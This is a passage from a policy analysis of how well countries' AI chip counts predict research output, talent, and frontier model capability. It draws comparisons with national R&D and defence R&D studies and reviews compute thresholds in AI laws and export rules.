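where Φ uses the bell curve to convert a number into a probability. "AI", "supercomputer" and "both" equal 1 if the description fits the paper and 0 otherwise, so a paper that used both gets all three coefficients. The table applies them to a paper that would otherwise have a 5% chance of introducing a new word.

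| Methods used | Coefficients that apply | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | 5% |
| AI only | 0.181 | 7.2% |
| Supercomputer only | 0.120 | 6.4% |
| Both | 0.181 + 0.120 + 0.277 | 14.3% |

Without the extra coefficient for using both, the last figure would be 9%. Bianchini and colleagues' own predictions are slightly higher, at 7–8% for either method alone and 16% for both. The controls include the number of authors, their earlier citations, the journal's prestige and the university's ranking. Even so, better researchers may find it easier to get supercomputer time.

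The regression also includes a separate constant, called a fixed effect, for each field, year and country. The country effects remove average differences between nations, so the coefficients compare a German paper that used a supercomputer with other German papers, not with American ones. They therefore cannot show whether countries with more compute produce more novel research. In separate regressions by region, the extra coefficient for using both was 0.32 in the United States, 0.29 in the European Union and 0.10 in China. The Chinese estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the other two.

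Bianchini and colleagues added up each country's capacity from 1995 to 2024 on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and compared the total with the country's number of highly cited, novel papers that used both AI and a supercomputer. Countries with more capacity had more such papers. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for country size, and large countries tend to have more of both. It also leaves out countries with no such papers, even if they had supercomputers, and including them could have weakened the result.

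The Top500 is a reasonable guide to the computers that public scientists use, but a bad one to the compute behind frontier models. It misses most private AI clusters because a machine appears only if its owner runs a standard benchmark and submits the score. To do that, a company would have to take thousands of chips off paid work and reveal its capacity to competitors. The benchmark also favours scientific machines such as Fugaku over AI clusters, and Chinese operators have largely stopped submitting new machines.

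Most of the AI papers in the study are also about using AI rather than improving it. Among 2024 papers that acknowledged a supercomputer, almost 15% applied AI to another subject and 4% were about AI itself.

### Universities and companies

The gap in compute between universities and companies developed over about a decade. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), many researchers who had moved to industry said they still did fundamentally the same type of research. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) found that companies' share of papers on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, grew faster after 2012, mainly because of large technology firms. By 2022, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), teams made up only of company researchers trained about 81% of large-scale models. One project using supercomputers at Oak Ridge,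 an American national laboratory, had less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model. The gap may be smaller in China, where state-sponsored laboratories give researchers unusually generous support.

Companies dominate large models but not the most-cited AI papers. Stanford HAI credits industry alone with 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, while industry's share of notable models kept growing. Companies have become more secretive about their best models, which probably explains some of the fall. The figures leave out papers that companies wrote with universities.

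Universities can earn many citations because most AI research does not involve training a large model from scratch. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 49% of papers studied how finished models run and behave, and 36% adapted existing models or analysed how models are adapted. Only 13% concerned pretraining, and those papers reported significantly more chips than the others. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the sample, which means many teams started from a model that a company had already paid to train.

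Compute therefore most clearly affects who can study pretraining at scale. This also explains why the gap is much smaller in published papers, where company involvement is associated with less than twice the capacity, than in model training, where the gap has exceeded a hundredfold. A country with few chips can have productive universities that work on other countries' models, so its publication record would be weak evidence of whether it could train its own.

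### Where leading researchers train and work

The best-known data on leading researchers come from NeurIPS, a highly selective AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference and a follow-up from 2022. The table compares both with Stanford HAI's publication figures and Epoch AI's estimate of where the world's AI compute has gone since 2022.

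| Measure | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7.2 |
| NeurIPS authors' workplaces, 2019 | 59% | 11% | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS authors' workplaces, 2022 | 42% | 28% | 1.5 |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2021 | 64 | 33 | 1.9 |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 1.1 |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 0.6 |
| All AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 0.4 |

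The American lead is far smaller in researchers and papers than in compute, and China is ahead in the two broadest measures. Those two measures are less reliable because the database listed no country for 39% of papers in 2024.

The changes over time fit less well with the idea that compute determines research strength. The American lead in NeurIPS researchers fell from 5.4 to 1.5 between the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Over almost the same three years, the Federal Reserve's count of known clusters went from even to an American lead of 1.6 to one. That count misses many Chinese machines, and the researcher samples are small, but both changes are large and in opposite directions. America's lead in top papers also shrank after 2021 as its lead in compute grew.

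Where researchers studied has changed even more than where they work. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% of the 2019 sample to nearly half in 2022. A first degree is a rough guide to where someone grew up, and many of these authors still work abroad. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that people of American and Chinese origin made up 75% of leading researchers at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019, and that the United States remained by far the leading workplace for the top 2% or so of researchers. For the 2025 conference, AI World identifies Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs, and also singles out MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the K2 models.

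Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, or 42% of the total across the 21 countries outside China that it charts. The United States has about 80% of the compute outside China, so its lead is smaller in people than in compute. India comes second with 50,460 people, eight times as many as Japan, although Japan had more known compute. A large pool of researchers doesn't guarantee notable models. Germany had 48,520 of these people but produced no notable models in 2025, while South Korea had 5,960 and produced five.

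### Measured migration

The United States' net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's 12-month rolling averages. Over the same period, the world's AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, and most of it went to the United States. This suggests that researchers don't move mainly to where compute is growing, although visa policy or weaker hiring may have outweighed the attraction of more chips. The data also exclude China, the most important country for this question.

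Sheehan and Zhuang fill part of that gap by following the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. By comparison, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) puts the rate for scientists of all kinds at a quarter, using the addresses on their publications to identify departures.

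The high proportion who stayed is only weak evidence that compute attracts researchers, because about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates already stayed long term before the recent boom in AI chips. Of the 87 who remained, 41 work for companies, more than half of them at seven technology giants. But 40 are professors, and universities have much less compute.

AI workers who change employers show a similar preference for technology companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) compares them with other workers leaving the same industries. In the United States in 2022, the AI workers went to technology firms more often, whichever industry they left. Those firms own many chips, but they also pay well and employ other good researchers. Separating these attractions would require comparing the chips the old and new employers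 had at the time of each move, which none of these studies does.

### Interviews and individual careers

Most claims that compute attracts researchers come without data. Dan Wang, for example, gives none in Freedom Frequency. KrASIA quotes a doctoral student in Texas who thinks 30% of the AI researchers around him return to China. That is three times the rate Sheehan and Zhuang measured, though today's students may behave differently from people who were already established in 2019.

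Some prominent researchers have moved to places with less compute. KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used about as much compute as the whole of China had. Yang Zhilin returned to China after completing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and in 2023 he founded Moonshot, which has since raised more than a billion dollars.

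Moonshot's founder was a researcher before raising the money that could pay for chips, and Mistral's founders were also experienced before their company had much compute. These cases can't show how often compute follows talent, because researchers who fail to raise money get little coverage. But where compute does follow talent, a country's chip count partly measures the quality of its researchers, and giving another country the same number of chips would not produce the same models.

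## Evidence from national research and development spending

Economists were comparing countries' spending on research and development (R&D) with its results long before anyone counted AI chips. R&D spending pays for researchers as well as their equipment, and it produces papers, patents and better weapons. The data go back decades and cover dozens of countries, so they can suggest how closely a national input usually predicts a national result and how long the result takes to appear.

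Ranking countries by their chips resembles the traditional way of measuring defence output, which *Defence Output Measures* (Hartley, 2011) describes. National security has no market price, so governments could not easily measure what their defence budgets produced, and they traditionally assumed that output equalled input. A country that spent twice as much counted as having twice as much defence, however badly it spent the money.

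### Output as a function of inputs

Economists can avoid that assumption by estimating a production function, a formula that relates output to several inputs at once. A common form is

output = E × Mᵃ × Pᵇ × Kᶜ

Here M is money, P is the number of researchers, K is existing knowledge and E is how efficiently the country combines them. The exponents a, b and c are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same.

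Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.5. Then 1% more money produces about 0.3% more output, and ten times the money produces 10^0.3 ≈ 2 times as much. Ten times the money and ten times the researchers produce 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as much. So a country that buys a lot of equipment without hiring people to use it gets a poor return.

Some results for AI can be put on the same scale. Parrack's figures imply that the speed of laboratories' research has an elasticity of about 0.5 with respect to compute, and Chen and colleagues' figures imply an elasticity of about 0.2 for citations to AI papers.

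Elasticities are hard to estimate from national data. Salaries make up much of R&D spending, so money and researchers tend to rise together, and their effects are hard to separate in a regression. Chips and talent also tend to rise together, which causes the same problem. E is whatever the other terms don't explain, so it includes errors in the data as well as real differences in skill.

### Patents and papers

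Stern, Porter and Furman (2000), in *The Determinants of National Innovative Capacity*, applied this approach to patents. They studied 17 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1973 to 1996, according to NBER's *What Drives R and D Productivity?*. A shorter version, Furman, Porter and Stern's *Understanding the Drivers of National Innovative Capacity* (2000), reports that a small set of observable factors describes international patenting well. Money and researchers account for much of the difference between countries, but policies such as openness to trade and protection of intellectual property matter too. The 17 countries also grew more alike in their capacity to innovate, so an early lead was not permanent. Doyle and O'Connor, in *Innovation Capacities in Advanced Economies*, later applied this approach to 23 economies, with particular attention to small ones.

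Patents are a doubtful measure of output, though. The economist de Rassenfosse describes a 2007 conference in Brussels where a speaker asked who thought patent counts reflect innovation, and nobody raised a hand. A country's count depends partly on which industries it has, because companies in some industries patent almost everything, while those in others keep their methods secret.

Studies of scientific papers give a clearer result. Cimini, Zaccaria and Gabrielli (2015), in *Investigating the interplay between fundamentals of national research systems*, compared 37 countries over 2004–2012. They divided each country's share of the world's citations by its share of the world's papers, so a score above 1 means its papers are cited more than average. They compared these scores with R&D spending as a share of GDP. Neither measure rises just because a country is large.

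University spending explained 72% of the variation in impact and company spending 27%. Spending in government laboratories explained 11%, but countries that spent more on them had slightly lower scores. These laboratories often work on practical problems and have less need to publish. Total spending across all three would probably have predicted impact less well than university spending alone, just as a country's chip count predicts its frontier AI capability less well if it includes chips used to select advertisements.

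The fitted line for universities gives sensible values only if spending is on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, doubling the share of GDP spent on university research adds about 0.3 to a country's score, whether the share starts at 0.2% or 0.4%, so each further gain of 0.3 requires twice as much additional spending as the last.

Cimini and colleagues estimated that publications change two to three years after funding does. They also found countries that did not follow the trend. Israel's impact rose while its spending fell, and Italy, Greece and Hungary improved quickly at roughly constant spending, partly thanks to European Union funds.

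Pan and colleagues found in 2012 that a nation's research impact grows in proportion to its funding once the funding passes a minimum. Fortin and Currie found in 2013 that an individual researcher's impact rises only weakly with funding and shows diminishing returns. Both findings can be true, because a country with more money can support more researchers instead of giving each one more funding.

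Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*, measure a country's efficiency using changes in funding and highly cited papers instead of their levels. They divide the percentage increase in highly cited papers by the percentage increase in funding. If two countries both raise funding by 20%, and their highly cited papers grow by 30% and 10%, their efficiencies are 1.5 and 0.5.

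Comparing changes in spending instead of levels removes many of the differences in how countries keep their accounts. A country that always leaves a third of its spending out of its statistics will still report the correct growth rate. The same would be true of compute if a list always missed the same share of China's chips, but that share changes whenever somebody finds a large site.

Countries differed greatly in efficiency, but in an article for ScienceNordic, Sandström and Van den Besselaar attribute nearly 70% of the variation in highly cited output between countries to overall funding. Everything else accounts for the remaining 30% or so, including the reforms that governments usually debate, such as making researchers compete for a larger share of their funding.

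These relationships are much closer than the one between compute and AI models. Cimini and colleagues' 72% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, while the rank correlation between known compute and notable models across ten economies was 0.46. One reason is that R&D spending is a broader input that includes researchers' pay. The fair equivalent in AI would be everything a country's developers spend on chips, staff and data. Another reason is that Cimini and colleagues studied nearly four times as many countries, with results across the whole range.

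### Efficiency rankings

Some economists use data envelopment analysis to rank countries by what they produce from a given input. The method compares each country with the best mixture of the others and doesn't require a formula for how inputs become outputs.

Suppose three countries each spend the same amount. Country A produces 100 papers and 20 patents, B produces 40 papers and 80 patents, and C produces 56 papers and 40 patents. A half-and-half mixture of A and B would produce 70 papers and 50 patents. C produces 80% of each, so its efficiency is 80%, while A and B score 100%.

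In 2007, Eric Wang and Weichiao Huang used the method to compare 30 countries, with R&D capital and staff as inputs and papers and patents as outputs. Fewer than half of the countries were fully efficient. More than two-thirds were small enough that a given percentage increase in inputs would have raised output by a larger percentage, which fits the idea that funding achieves little below some minimum.

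The efficiency scores depend heavily on the analyst's choices. A country with the highest ratio of any one output to any one input scores 100%, so adding more outputs makes more countries look efficient. One exceptional country, or a data error that makes a country look exceptional, lowers the scores of the rest. An AI version of this analysis with ten economies, two inputs (chips and researchers) and three outputs (papers, notable models and the score of the best model) would probably rate so many economies fully efficient that the ranking would be of little use.

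### Military equipment

Studies of weapons are a closer parallel to a race for the best AI systems, because they measure how good a country's equipment is, not how much it produces. In *The Effect of Defence R&D on Military Equipment Quality*, Middleton, Bowns and colleagues (2006) used open sources to score the equipment of ten nations from 1971 to 2005. They compared the scores with each nation's spending on defence R&D back to 1951. They concluded that nations "got what they paid for", since those that spent more had better equipment. Differences in quality correlated most strongly with spending 10 to 25 years earlier.

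Hartley, a member of that team, says we can also express a difference in quality as a lead in years, much like a capability lag. From 1991 to 2001, American equipment was six years ahead of Britain's, seven ahead of France's and 12 ahead of Sweden's.

Daffix and Jacquin (2009) report in *Defense R&D and national R&D systems* that the United States spent six times as much on defence R&D as six European countries combined. Their 2005 figures for the six countries add up to $11.5 billion, which implies about $69 billion for the United States.

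| Country | Defence R&D, 2005 | American spending as a multiple | American lead, 1991–2001 | Lead per tenfold gap in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $4.1 billion | 17 | 6 years | 4.9 years |
| France | $3.9 billion | 18 | 7 years | 5.6 years |
| Sweden | $0.4 billion | about 170 | 12 years | 5.4 years |

The last column tests whether the lead depends on the logarithm of the spending ratio, as the delay formula assumes for AI. If it does, every tenfold gap in spending should add the same number of years to the lead, and here each one adds about five. Hartley's own spending figures, for a slightly later period, give 4.3 to 5.6 years. Under the delay formula, a tenfold gap in training compute adds only 8.6 months if efficiency grows sixfold a year.

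Three countries are too few to establish a rule. The spending figures are also more recent than the equipment, for which the relevant budgets were those of the 1970s and 1980s. If the American spending advantage was smaller then, each tenfold gap in spending corresponded to a difference of more than five years.

Still, Britain trailed by far less than its budget would suggest. Suppose that American defence R&D had grown by 5% a year and that nothing else affected quality. A 17-fold gap would then put Britain

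ln 17 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 58 years

behind. The measured lead was six years, so this calculation is wrong by a factor of nearly ten. Similar arithmetic for China's compute overestimated its AI lag by a factor of three or more. Britain could buy American equipment and share American research as an ally, and each additional dollar of American research probably achieved less than the one before. Closer access to American technology might also explain why Britain was slightly ahead of France, although France spent more than Britain in 1995.

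The long delay is hard to measure precisely because defence budgets change slowly. A nation that spent heavily in 1965 usually spent heavily in 1980 too, so either year's budget would correlate with the quality of its tanks in 1990. This may be why the estimate of 10 to 25 years is so wide. Nations with large defence budgets also tend to have strong engineering industries, which would improve their weapons even if research money produced more in some countries than in others.

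Scoring military equipment also involves judgement. Whether a tank with a better gun and thinner armour scores higher depends on the weight given to each, just as scores on a capability index depend on the weight given to each benchmark. *Measuring Quality of Military Equipment* (Olsson, 2022) proposes another way to estimate quality and tries it on tanks. The preliminary results show that American and western European tanks have traditionally been better, but modern Russian and Chinese tanks have narrowed the gap.

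Countries without their own research can buy what others sell. Chemistry World reports a British defence estimate that the country's R&D puts it about 12 years ahead of a competitor who buys equipment off the shelf. A defence ministry has a reason to make its research sound valuable, so the true advantage may be smaller. Even a six-year lead would be much longer than the one in AI, where open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

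### The European and Swedish paradoxes

Some places seem to have strong research but weak products. In 1995 the European Commission popularised the idea of a European paradox, in which Europe produces excellent science but fails to turn it into commercial success. A few years later, Charles Edquist and Maureen McKelvey described a Swedish paradox, in which Sweden spends an unusually large share of its income on R&D but makes relatively few high-technology products. Of the six European countries that Daffix and Jacquin compare, only Sweden had reached the European target of spending 3% of GDP on R&D.

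The consultancy BCG reports a newer example in defence. In six of nine emerging technologies, Europe has produced more of the most-cited 10% of papers over the past decade than any other region. But the experts BCG consulted rank Europe third at developing 18 of 19 important applications.

Critics of the European paradox doubt that Europe's science is as strong as supporters of the idea believe. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues argued in 2006 that Europe trailed the United States in the most influential research as well as in industry, which would make its weak commercial results unsurprising. Counting methods can hide such a weakness. Cimini and colleagues gave every country with an author on a paper full credit for it, and they acknowledge that this favours European countries, which collaborate across borders more than the United States does. BCG's measure could also overstate Europe's strength,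 since a region can have many papers in the top 10% and few in the top 0.1%.

The Swedish paradox may have more to do with where companies put their factories. Companies carried out about three-quarters of Sweden's R&D in 2005, and large multinationals can do research at home while making the products elsewhere. The research is then productive, but part of the resulting output is counted in other countries' production statistics.

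The United Arab Emirates can look like a similar paradox in AI because its chip count includes chips that mostly serve American companies. Sweden's mismatch has the opposite cause, since its statistics include the input but miss some of the output.

### How compute differs from research spending

Compute produces results sooner than defence R&D does. Switzerland's Apertus model took about 20 months, while new weapons take at least a decade. The dates still matter because compute grows much faster. British defence R&D rose by about a quarter between 1995 and 2005, whereas new AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Comparing a model with chips counted one year too late can therefore cause a larger error than comparing a tank with an R&D budget dated ten years too late.

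Research spending and AI compute both show diminishing returns. In a monograph on fighters, tanks and cruisers, Alach finds that each new generation takes longer to arrive and brings a smaller improvement. The evidence for compute is better in one respect, because developers can train the same design with different amounts of compute and measure the result, while researchers can't observe the same country under two different research budgets.

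Knowledge crosses borders in both fields too. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) used patents from defence organisations to test the common belief that military inventions spread less than civilian ones, and found no difference. But patents leave out whatever inventors keep secret, so the result may not hold for the most sensitive weapons. AI spreads in a more complete form, because an open-weight model is a finished product, while a patent describes an invention that the reader still has to build. A country's own compute should therefore be a much weaker predictor of the best model it can use than its own research is of the best weapon it can field.

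Countries differ greatly in how efficiently they use both research spending and AI compute, but an efficiency advantage probably lasts longer in research. Sandström and Van den Besselaar connect efficient research systems with generous core funding for universities and careful evaluation of finished work, and governments change such institutions slowly. AI methods can spread within months, so a country that gets unusually good models from its chips this year may lose that advantage by next year.

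The largest difference between research spending and compute is how fast they lose value. Economists often assume that the value of past research falls by about 15% a year, which leaves just over half after four years. Chips drop out of frontier training after roughly four years, but a country that stops buying them loses its share of the world's compute much sooner. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, it grows 39-fold in four years, and a country that started with 10% and bought nothing would end up with about 0.25%.

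Buying chips is more like buying tanks than paying for research, because chips soon go out of date. Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK?* observes that many military purchases quickly become obsolete, while defence spending on innovation has a larger and more lasting effect on growth. London Business School's *Defence spending fuels innovation but not how you think* describes how Paolo Surico and Juan Antolin-Diaz used 125 years of quarterly data to trace the effects of American public spending over as long as 15 years. A country that trains people while its chips are new keeps their skills after the chips are out of date, if those people stay.

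### Totals and maxima

The most serious problem with the parallel is that national research output is a total or an average, while frontier capability is a maximum. Every paper adds to a country's count, but a second model that is worse than the first adds nothing to its frontier capability.

Suppose country A has one laboratory with 100 units of compute, and country B has ten laboratories with 20 units each, for twice as much compute in total. If each laboratory's research output rises with the square root of its compute, A produces √100 = 10 units of research and B produces 10 × √20 ≈ 45, so B looks far stronger in any study of papers. But each of B's laboratories has only a fifth of the compute of A's. If their methods are equally good, the delay formula puts B's best model about six months behind A's, though B's ten attempts at finding a good recipe would recover some of that time. Because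 of diminishing returns, spreading an input over many teams usually increases research output, but it often makes the best model worse.

Weapons are an intermediate case. Their quality doesn't add up across projects as paper counts do, but a defence budget is split among aircraft, ships and tanks, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another. Defence and AI also differ in who controls the resources. Daffix and Jacquin describe the government as the only buyer of weapons, so it can put much of the budget into a single aircraft, whereas American and Chinese AI chips belong mostly to competing companies. A country's defence budget should therefore predict its best fighter better than its total compute predicts its best AI model, unless the government gathers the country's chips into one project.

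## Consequences for capability assessments and compute-based rules

Government analysts use compute figures in rankings and briefings on each country's AI capability, and lawmakers write these figures into rules. The evidence on national chip counts applies to the assessments and to rules that limit chips, but much less to rules about individual models.

### How national indices count chips

Most broad national AI indices give chips little or no weight. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index averages four areas: digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Its infrastructure indicators include internet access but not AI chips. The 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, counted Top500 supercomputers as one of several infrastructure indicators. Infrastructure was one of three groups within one of three pillars, so supercomputers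 made up a few per cent of a country's score. TRG Datacenters' ranking, by contrast, orders countries by compute alone.

Prabhakar and colleagues score national AI policy, and they deliberately don't reward a country merely for having more compute, a larger economy or a larger workforce. They record compute as background, because a government with its own machines can support independent tests of AI systems, while one that relies on foreign cloud companies has fewer options. Leaving compute out of the score is reasonable for judging a country's laws, but it means the score doesn't indicate what models the country's developers can build.

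An index of readiness to use AI can also reasonably give chips a low weight, because a country can use models that others have trained. Readers go wrong when they treat such an index as a ranking of AI power.

Changing the weight on chips would not fully solve the problem, because a weighted average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose country A scores 90 for compute and 10 for talent, while country B scores 50 for both. With equal weights, both average 50. But if a country needs both chips and people who can use them, A should rank lower. Taking the square root of the product instead gives A 30 and B 50. But this method also lets a single inaccurate figure distort the score more. An index that multiplied its indicators would have lowered China's score even further because of the clusters that Epoch AI could not find.

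### Gross and net resources

The political scientist Michael Beckley identified a similar problem with measures of national power in his 2018 article *The Power of Nations*. Common gross measures, such as GDP, count what a country produces without deducting what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. As a rough measure of the net resources that remain, Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per person. If two countries each have a GDP of $1 trillion, but one has 20 million people and the other 100 million, the first scores five times higher. Low net resources help explain why China, which had one of the largest economies of the nineteenth century, repeatedly lost to Britain and Japan.

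A national chip count is also a gross figure. To estimate what the country's best developer can use to build models, an analyst has to make several deductions:

net compute = chips in the country × share that domestic developers control × leading developer's share of those × share it uses for research

The analyst then adds any research capacity that the developer rents abroad. Few of these shares are public, but rough estimates are still useful. If domestic developers control half of a country's chips, the leading developer has a third of that half, and it uses half of its chips for research, its net compute is a twelfth of the national total.

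Beckley's shortcut can be adapted to compute by multiplying a country's total compute by its compute per developer. In the earlier example, one country had a single laboratory with 100 units of compute and another had ten laboratories with 20 units each. The second country ranks higher on total compute, 200 to 100, but the first ranks higher on the product, 10,000 to 4,000, and its larger laboratory has the better chance of producing the best model. This version of the shortcut is untested, and it ignores the advantage of having ten attempts at finding a good method.

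### Four indicators and their errors

Analysts assessing frontier capability should therefore start with the compute available to a country's leading developers, then also consider the tested performance of the country's best models, its talent and its AI revenue. Each of these measures has a different kind of error.

The main problem with compute is missing information. Pilz and Khan's range for the American lead over China spans a factor of three, and the way developers divide their chips between research and users adds more uncertainty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this division, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check its figures. If several developers did the same, analysts could estimate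 net compute instead of guessing.

Model scores are more precise, but not precise enough to separate close competitors. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about six months of progress at the recent rate. A reported lag of four months could therefore be a real difference or noise in the tests.

A country's measured share of AI talent depends more on how talent is assigned to countries than on sampling error. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample of 675 people, 11% worked in China, so the true share was probably between about 9% and 13%. But in the 2022 follow-up, China's share was 28% by workplace and nearly half by first degree. An assessment of what a country can do now should use the workplace figure, while the first-degree figure is more relevant to how many researchers it might attract back.

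Revenue indicates whether a developer can pay for its next model, but the figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so a three-month-old estimate could have been too low by a factor of three.

### A short assessment of the United Arab Emirates

A country's gross compute can be far larger than its net compute, as in the United Arab Emirates. TRG Datacenters credits the country with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, almost all of them planned. Under the split in the reported draft agreement with the United States, Emirati developers have 28,000 to 42,000 H100-equivalents in the two campus buildings completed by December 2026, less than 0.2% of the gross figure.

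OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its compute has since grown at the rate of the world's new capacity, it now has just over four million, or 100 to 150 times as many as the Emirati developers have. For that ratio, the delay formula gives a lag of 17 to 19 months if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and 15 to 24 months if the growth rate can be anywhere from threefold to tenfold.

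Tests of Emirati models had similar results. K2-V2 was 7 to 15 months behind Alibaba's models when MBZUAI's institute released it in December 2025. If Alibaba was four to eight months behind the American frontier, K2-V2 was 11 to 23 months behind it. The newer K2 Horizon may have reduced that lag.

The other two indicators are weaker. At least two Emirati institutions, the Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI, have trained large models from scratch, but MBZUAI's institute also has offices in Paris and Silicon Valley, so it is unclear how many of its experienced staff work in the country. Revenue matters less than usual because the state can pay. Unlike the ranking that put the country second in the world, a short assessment would put Emirati models one to two years behind the frontier and note that the country has at least two experienced teams, ample money and a supply of chips that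 depends on American permission.

### Where chip counts are more useful than model scores

A benchmark score does not show how many copies of a model a country can run. Chip counts do, because running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token:

copies = chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

K2 Horizon's largest model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, which takes 4.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second and the chips achieve 10% of their rated speed, one H100 can run about 43 copies. The Emirati developers' chips could then run 1.2 to 1.8 million copies, and the two campus buildings could run six to nine million. The 10% is an assumption, and memory bandwidth may reduce the number of copies, but that number would still rise roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

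Chip counts also help in judging how long a lead may last. Model scores reflect chips that developers used months ago, while chips now being installed will train future models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of research in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two countries have equal research workforces, the one with ten times the research compute makes software progress about 2.8 times as fast. It would tend to extend its lead unless its rival could copy the new methods.

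AI that does research could make chip counts even more informative. The evaluation organisation METR estimates that Anthropic's research has accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below 50% after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic gave its researchers. On either estimate, chips now provide some of the research labour as well as the compute for experiments. If AI agents did all the research, ten times the chips could provide ten times the labour and ten times the compute. The formula would then give ten times the progress instead of 2.8 times.

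### Rules about training runs and rules about chips

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of compute that triggers a law or policy. Most current thresholds apply to the compute used to train one model, while export rules limit the chips that a country or company can obtain.

| Rule | Amount of compute | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | One model's training |
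| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | One model's training |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | One model's training |
| American diffusion rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | About 50,000 H100s up to 2027 | Most countries' imports |
| American rental rule, November 2026 | About 750 H100s | Data centres serving Chinese companies |

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is equally capable. These provisions have applied since August 2025. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Regulation 2026/1744 later changed the schedule for several duties, but those concern high-risk uses of AI, a separate part of the Act.

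California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

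New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test based on training cost and a separate provision for distilled models. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to that December is closer to California's law. It includes the same $500 million revenue test and takes effect in January 2027.

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before companies had to comply. The rule exempted the United States and 18 close allies, kept the existing bans on countries such as China, and capped chip exports to all other countries. The basic cap was 790 million units of total processing performance per country, or about 49,000 H100s at 16,000 units each. Companies with approved status could exceed it. The rule also used a training threshold, restricting exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more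 than 10²⁶ operations.

Evidence about national compute bears directly only on limits like this cap. A finding that China builds strong models with few chips helps predict what a cap would achieve, but doesn't show whether a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is dangerous. A country with 50,000 H100s at the end of 2025 would have had about 1/34 of OpenAI's compute, or a lag of 13 months by the delay formula. If OpenAI's compute then grew 2.5-fold a year while the cap stayed fixed, the lag would grow by about 3.4 months a year.

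Such a cap would not have kept a country below the training thresholds, because 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. It also would not have stopped the country from downloading an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier. Its most certain effect would have been to limit how many copies of a model the country could run.

### The case for training thresholds

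Training-compute thresholds became popular because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities directly would be better, but notes that people often discover them only after training or even release. By then, someone may have misused the model or stolen its parameters. A compute threshold lets a regulator ask for a risk assessment before training begins.

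Thresholds can also spare small developers from regulation. Belfield expected frontier training to cost billions of dollars, which would let regulators concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Few companies could afford a training run above the threshold, and for those that could, compliance would cost little by comparison.

Belfield proposes using the same dependence on chips internationally. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that countries regulate frontier AI properly, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. He thinks this would be easier than controlling nuclear equipment, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

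All of this assumes that compute will continue to drive progress. Belfield says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if methods became significantly more efficient or training no longer needed concentrated data centres. He also expected the 10²⁶ threshold to rise over time, so that it would still cover only a few frontier models.

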